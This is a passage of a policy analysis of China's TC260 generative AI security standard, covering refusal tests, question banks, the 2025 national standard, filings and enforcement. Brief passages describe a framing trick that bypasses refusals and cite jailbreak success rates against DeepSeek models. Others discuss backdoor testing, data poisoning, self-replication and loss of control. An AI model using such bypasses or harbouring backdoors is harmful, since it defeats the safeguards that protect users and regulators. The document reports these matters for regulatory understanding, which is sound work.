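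The limit on refusals is looser than it seems, because the provider writes the questions and can choose easy ones. The provider can also let the model refuse every question on one topic. If 20 of the 500 permitted questions are about heroic martyrs, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that refuses all 12 and nothing else will usually stay within the limit of 15. A model that refused two topics of this size would refuse about 24 questions and fail.

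The final version also adds an exception for specialised models. If history is outside a medical chatbot's field, for instance, its provider does not need to include Chinese history among the questions the model should answer, but must then include it among those the model should refuse.

Bit Wise notes that none of these tests requires red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into breaking its rules. A model might refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese models resist such simple tricks in practice. A separate March 2024 standard on machine-learning security has detailed requirements on adversarial attacks, which may partly fill this gap.

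### "Shall", "should" and "partly met"

In the Chinese text, 应 (yīng, "shall") marks a requirement and 宜 (yí, "should") marks a recommendation. CSET's translation of the October draft uses "shall" for the sizes of the keyword list and the question banks. The Chinese text of the final keeps the same numbers but uses 宜 for all of them.

| Item | Figure in both versions | Status in the final |
| --- | --- | --- |
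| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each risk in A.1 and 100 for each in A.2 | Recommended |
| Question bank for the first test | 2,000 questions, with 50 for each risk in A.1 and A.2 and 20 for each other risk | Recommended |
| Two question banks for the refusal tests | 500 questions each, with 20 for each risk or topic | Recommended |
| Sample sizes | 1,000 or 300 questions | Required |
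| Pass marks | 90%, 95% and 5% | Required |

The final keeps the draft's numbers for keyword lists and question banks, but providers no longer have to meet them. Geopolitechs wrote that these specifications had not changed, which is true only of the numbers. CSET's English translation of the final obscures the change because it uses "shall" for the 500 forbidden questions where the Chinese has 宜 ("should").

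The required sample sizes still set a lower limit for the question banks, because a provider needs at least 1,000 different questions for the first test and 300 for each refusal test. The keyword list has no such minimum. It must be "comprehensive" and cover the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2, but a provider can argue that 4,000 well-chosen words are enough.

The new update schedules are recommendations too. Providers should update their keywords at least once a week and their question banks at least once a month, but they must update both promptly when security requires it. Bit Wise links the monthly updates to changing censorship directives, which would explain why a fixed list soon becomes outdated.

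Recommendations do not count towards the overall verdict in the assessment report, so a service with a short keyword list can still be rated "fully met". A service that fails one requirement, even if the provider plans to comply later, is rated "partly met", the same as one that fails dozens. The verdict is "not met at all" only if a service fails every clause. Even a very bad service would be unlikely to do that, because a working email address for complaints meets one clause.

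The document also leaves unclear how a failed test affects the verdict. The pass marks are in chapter 9, which the assessor does not judge clause by clause, and no rule links a score of, say, 85% to a particular clause. An official who wants to know how a model performed has to read the test results as well as the verdict.

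## The national standard of 2025 and how the rules work in practice

TC260 began drafting a national standard on generative AI services in June 2023, four months before the October draft. The October draft and the February final served as interim rules while that work continued. The resulting standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps most of the February final but drops several of its most discussed clauses and makes most of the test scores advisory.

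### From the February final to the national standard

Geopolitechs, drawing on the committee's account, says that a drafting group studied the technology and its uses in China and abroad and wrote a preliminary draft. In August and September 2023, the group reported to a working group on big data security and to the experts who review new standards projects. In March 2024, TC260 invited more drafters to make the work more open and the standard more practical, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services*.

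SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security* reports that on 28 April 2024 TC260 briefed companies on pilot trials, in which they would assess their own services against the new text with training and advice from a technical support group. The May 2024 draft was then open for public comment for two months. The final standard was published on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

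TC260 said it turned its technical document into a standard because the Interim Measures are too general for companies to apply without more detail, and because the February final already had "a good consensus" among regulators and companies, many of which were using it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's introduction to the 2025 text adds that new risks make a security baseline urgent. These reasons do not explain why any particular clause was removed.

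The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, six more than the February final. They include DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and the phone maker OPPO, but not Zhipu AI, Baichuan or SenseTime, which all helped draft the February final.

Two companion standards share the main standard's dates of issue and entry into force. The State Administration for Market Regulation's GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning, from collection to use. It is partly meant to protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. GB/T 45674 covers labelling, including the software, the written rules and the management of labellers. The main standard suggests using both for more detail but does not require it.

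TC260 put the main standard on its website on 30 June 2025, two months after it was issued. CSET (2025) called such delays a step backward in transparency. In December 2025, seven weeks after the two companion standards took effect, it had still found no public full text of either, though the news service MLex hosts copies of both in Chinese. The organisations that drafted the standards presumably had the texts, so the delay will have hurt smaller firms and outside researchers most.

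### What TC260 removed

Most of the removals date from the May 2024 draft, less than three months after the February final.

| February final | May 2024 draft | National standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services built on third-party foundation models must use filed ones | Removed | Absent |
| Providers should watch for long-term risks, such as self-replicating AI | Removed | Absent |
| No training on content that the authorities block | Removed | Absent |
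| Action against users after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes its own numbers | Same as the May 2024 draft |
| Provider assesses the supply chain of its chips, software, tools and computing power | Kept | Removed |
| Provider searches training data for the main risks of copyright and other infringement | Kept | Replaced by a general duty not to infringe |
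| Labellers get enough time for each task | Kept | Removed |
| Security labelling rules cover all 31 listed risks | Kept | Recommended only |

Some of these removals matter less than they seem. Providers must still filter their data for illegal and unhealthy information, so they cannot train on a banned political essay even though the ban on blocked content is gone. However, they may now be able to use harmless pages from a foreign website that the authorities block, as far as this standard is concerned. The new rule on suspending users lets providers set a higher limit for forum moderators and others with a good reason to enter prohibited text.

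The supply-chain clause lasted from February 2024 to April 2025, and TC260 has not explained its removal. Under the clause, providers were to assess a problem that most could do little about, since no chatbot company controls the supply of advanced chips.

The change to the copyright clause may affect developers more. The national standard still requires a policy, a responsible person and a complaints channel, but it replaces the required search for infringement with a general duty not to infringe other people's rights. CSET's introduction to its translation describes the final text as adding procedures to keep out copyrighted works "unless the model developer has explicit permission". The Chinese text does not require explicit permission, and it leaves the legality of training on copyrighted works to the courts.

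### What TC260 added

The 2025 text defines a data source as a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. This makes the 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy information easier to apply, because a provider can no longer treat an entire web crawl as one source. The provider can still average the good and bad parts of a large platform that uses a single domain.

Providers must now also test their models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain word or pattern appears in the input. They must deal with any they find, for instance through further fine-tuning. The May 2024 draft had mentioned backdoor attacks only as one kind of malicious input to monitor. The duty is especially relevant to companies that build on a downloaded model, because they did not see how it was trained. The standard does not name a detection method, and the assessor only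 checks that the provider has a plan and records of its tests.

A new clause covers on-device models, which run on a phone or computer instead of on the provider's servers. Such a model can work offline, beyond the reach of the provider's usual filters. The provider must therefore:

- have users activate the service through an official channel;
- install a security module that checks answers on the device, using keyword lists or similar tools;
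- keep security logs, which the device can upload when it is online or export locally;
- update the keywords and security settings whenever the device connects, and repair vulnerabilities in the model;
- repeatedly warn users who have gone a long time without a major update.

The clause does not limit what the logs may contain or how long the provider may keep them. Regulators are already handling on-device services. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts seven on-device phone services among the generative AI services filed in July and August 2026.

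The largest addition is Appendix B, which fills more than half of the document. In the May 2024 draft, this appendix had only a few pages of test figures. The final version specifies, for each clause of the standard, which records an assessor should read, how much to sample and which result counts as conforming. TC260 also added outside assessment agencies to the intended readers.

| Subject | What the assessor samples | Result needed |
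| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of sources | At least 10% of the provider's own records of source checks | No use of a source above the 5% limit |
| Self-collected data | At least 1,000 items, then 100 of those | Collection records for all 1,000; none of the 100 collected against an express prohibition |
| Commercial data | At least 10% of purchase records | Contract, seller's evidence and the provider's review in every case |
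| Personal information | At least 4,000 items from all training data | Consent or another lawful ground wherever personal information appears |
| Labelling | At least 10 task files | Different people label and review |

These checks vary widely in strictness. If a provider scraped 1% of its self-collected data from websites that forbid scraping, a random sample of 100 items would contain none of that data more than a third of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The check on personal information is far harder to pass. If only one item in 1,000 contains personal information without a lawful ground, a sample of 4,000 will be free of such items less than 2% of the time (0.999^4000 ≈ 0.018). A provider can pass the content test, which uses a sample of the same size, with 160 bad items. A provider that trains on web data will have to rely heavily on the rule that allows reasonable use of information people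 have made public.

For copyright, the assessor interviews the responsible person, reads the technical plan and puts test questions to the finished service to see how it handles infringement. The assessor does not search the training data for protected works. In this area at least, TC260 has moved some way towards controlling outputs instead of inputs, as Alibaba's researchers had asked.

### Which scores still bind

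In the February final, all the pass marks were requirements. TC260 moved them all to an appendix "for reference" in the May 2024 draft. The national standard returned only one to the main text, which says that at least 90% of the model's sampled answers "shall" be free of the 31 listed risks. The 96% and 98% marks for training data, the 95% and 5% marks for refusals, and the recommended sizes of the keyword list and question banks remain in Appendix B, which is advisory.

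Because the whole standard is recommended, "shall" here means that a provider must reach 90% to claim that it meets the standard. For the method of measuring this score, the main text refers to Appendix B, which is advisory. A provider could in principle use different questions, but it would have to justify them to the officials who review its filing.

The main text requires a model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an attempt to elicit prohibited content. No model would meet that requirement literally, so the advisory figure in the appendix helps providers by allowing a model to refuse up to 5% of permitted questions.

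The appendix also broadened some tests. Assessors now sample text, image, audio and video training data separately, so clean text can't make up for a bad image collection. The question banks must cover every language the service supports, whereas the May 2024 draft mentioned only the types of content. A model that gives acceptable answers in Chinese but not in English should therefore fail more often.

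The February final required three signatures on the assessment report and allowed a verdict of "partly met", but these rules had been dropped by May 2024. Under the standard's Appendix B, each clause is either conforming or not. A model that gives clean answers 85% of the time now clearly fails the clause on outputs, whereas the result was uncertain under the February final. Providers also have no option to show that another measure achieves the same effect, or to promise to comply later. This seems stricter, but the standard still sets no number of failed clauses that should block a filing.

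### Self-testing, filings and penalties

Providers still do nearly all of this testing themselves. Bit Wise reported in 2024, citing people in the industry, that essentially nobody hired an outside agency. Officials also run their own tests before launch, which may use different questions from those in the standard.

According to NetEase, provincial offices often want more than the written minimum. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions for the main test of model outputs instead of the suggested 2,000. NetEase sells compliance services, so it gains if the process looks demanding, and one of its subsidiaries helped to draft the national standard. But its business also depends on knowing what officials accept.

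The number of filed services has grown quickly.

| Date | Services filed in total |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 302 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 |
| End of 2025 | 748 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The total for the end of 2024 is calculated from the 446 new filings for 2025 reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By the same date, local offices had also registered 955 applications that only call a filed model.

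Completed filings rose from an average of about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, so the national standard has not visibly slowed approvals. Many providers were probably meeting similar demands already. The totals cover only completed filings, so they do not show how many companies gave up or how long the others waited.

Published penalties concern services that avoided the process. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a CAC list of ten enforcement cases carried by Xinhua, includes two that involved generative AI. A Jiangsu company ran two websites without a security assessment, using them as an "API relay station" that passed users' questions to several large models. The local office issued a warning and ordered the company to correct the fault and discipline those responsible. A Sichuan company offered chat and image generation through a WeChat mini-program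 without the required AI labels or a security assessment, and the authorities took the program offline.

The notice cites the Interim Measures and other binding rules instead of TC260's standard, and neither company's offence was a poor test score. The Jiangsu case also shows that the assessment rules can apply to a company that calls someone else's model. The notice gives neither the models' names nor their filing status.

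The filings and penalties show that regulators require companies to go through the procedure, but they do not settle CSET's doubt that Chinese AI companies will heed the standards. A company could complete the procedure with carefully prepared records about its training data. Appendix B gives assessors better questions to ask, but many of its checks begin with documents that the provider wrote.

Independent tests can at least measure what the models output. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) turned the 31 listed risks into a public benchmark and applied it to ten Chinese models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) later used the benchmark to test DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The test included multiple-choice questions on recognising risky content and open questions that a model should refuse.

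Another study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), found wide differences between Chinese models. Attempts to draw harmful answers from Tencent's Hunyuan succeeded only 1.9% of the time on average. Under jailbreak attacks, which use tricks to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek-V3 was on average 66.8% more vulnerable than the other standard Chinese models. Models that display their reasoning were even more vulnerable, apparently because attackers could exploit it.

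These results date from before the national standard took effect, and newer models may do better. They still show why it matters that the standard does not require its tests to include jailbreaks. The 2025 text partly addresses this gap. As an example of good training practice, it suggests building a set of questions known to draw risky answers from the model, using them to improve it and testing it again after each update. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) examines both resistance to jailbreaks and compliance with Chinese content rules.

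### How outsiders read the changes

Geopolitechs interprets the removal of the foundation-model clause as a concession to industry. Chinese companies and many experts had criticised the restriction, and TC260 dropped it within three months, which supports this interpretation. The newsletter also concludes that providers are now free to fine-tune models such as Llama 3. This overstates their freedom, because a service built on an unfiled foreign model still needs a full filing, which officials can reject.

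The drafters who removed the clause later added backdoor tests, on-device filters and a very strict check on personal information, so the concession was not part of a general loosening of the rules. Industry got relief mainly from duties that blocked a whole way of building a product or that no company could fully carry out.

Most outside analysts agree that political content is the main concern of China's AI rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. The national standard fits this view, since Appendix B reserves the extra keywords and questions for political risks. CSET's introduction to the May 2024 draft is less careful. It describes the draft as mainly targeting content "the Communist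 Party finds objectionable", but its examples include pornography, defamation and copyright infringement, which many other governments also restrict. The Chinese rules are distinctive for the weight they give to political content and for the official test before launch.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets the standard's numbers as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". The numbers do show that regulators will set measurable limits on AI, but they measure how often a model produces prohibited or unhelpful content. A model could score 100% and still be able to help with a cyberattack or copy itself to another computer.

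TC260 now addresses dangers of that kind in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. It first published the framework in September 2024, four months after cutting the sentence on long-term risks from the draft standard, and released version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer describe the new version's warnings that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a new appendix that lists loss of human control first. The proposed countermeasures include keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

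TC260 has not said that it moved the subject from one document to the other. The change in legal weight is smaller than it looks, because the old sentence was not binding and neither is the framework. The framework contains much more on the subject.

Other recent texts have not filled the gap. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies set out four severity levels and a procedure for reporting incidents, but mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in October 2025 that promises better risk monitoring but places no new duties on developers. Geopolitechs observes in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules and instead keeps its influence through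 TC260.

The standard omits this subject even though at least two of its individual drafters were familiar with it. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote an article in *Science* that, according to AI Safety in China, recommends a more cautious approach to the most advanced models because of possible "extreme risks". A binding or at least testable rule may still follow, since TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework.
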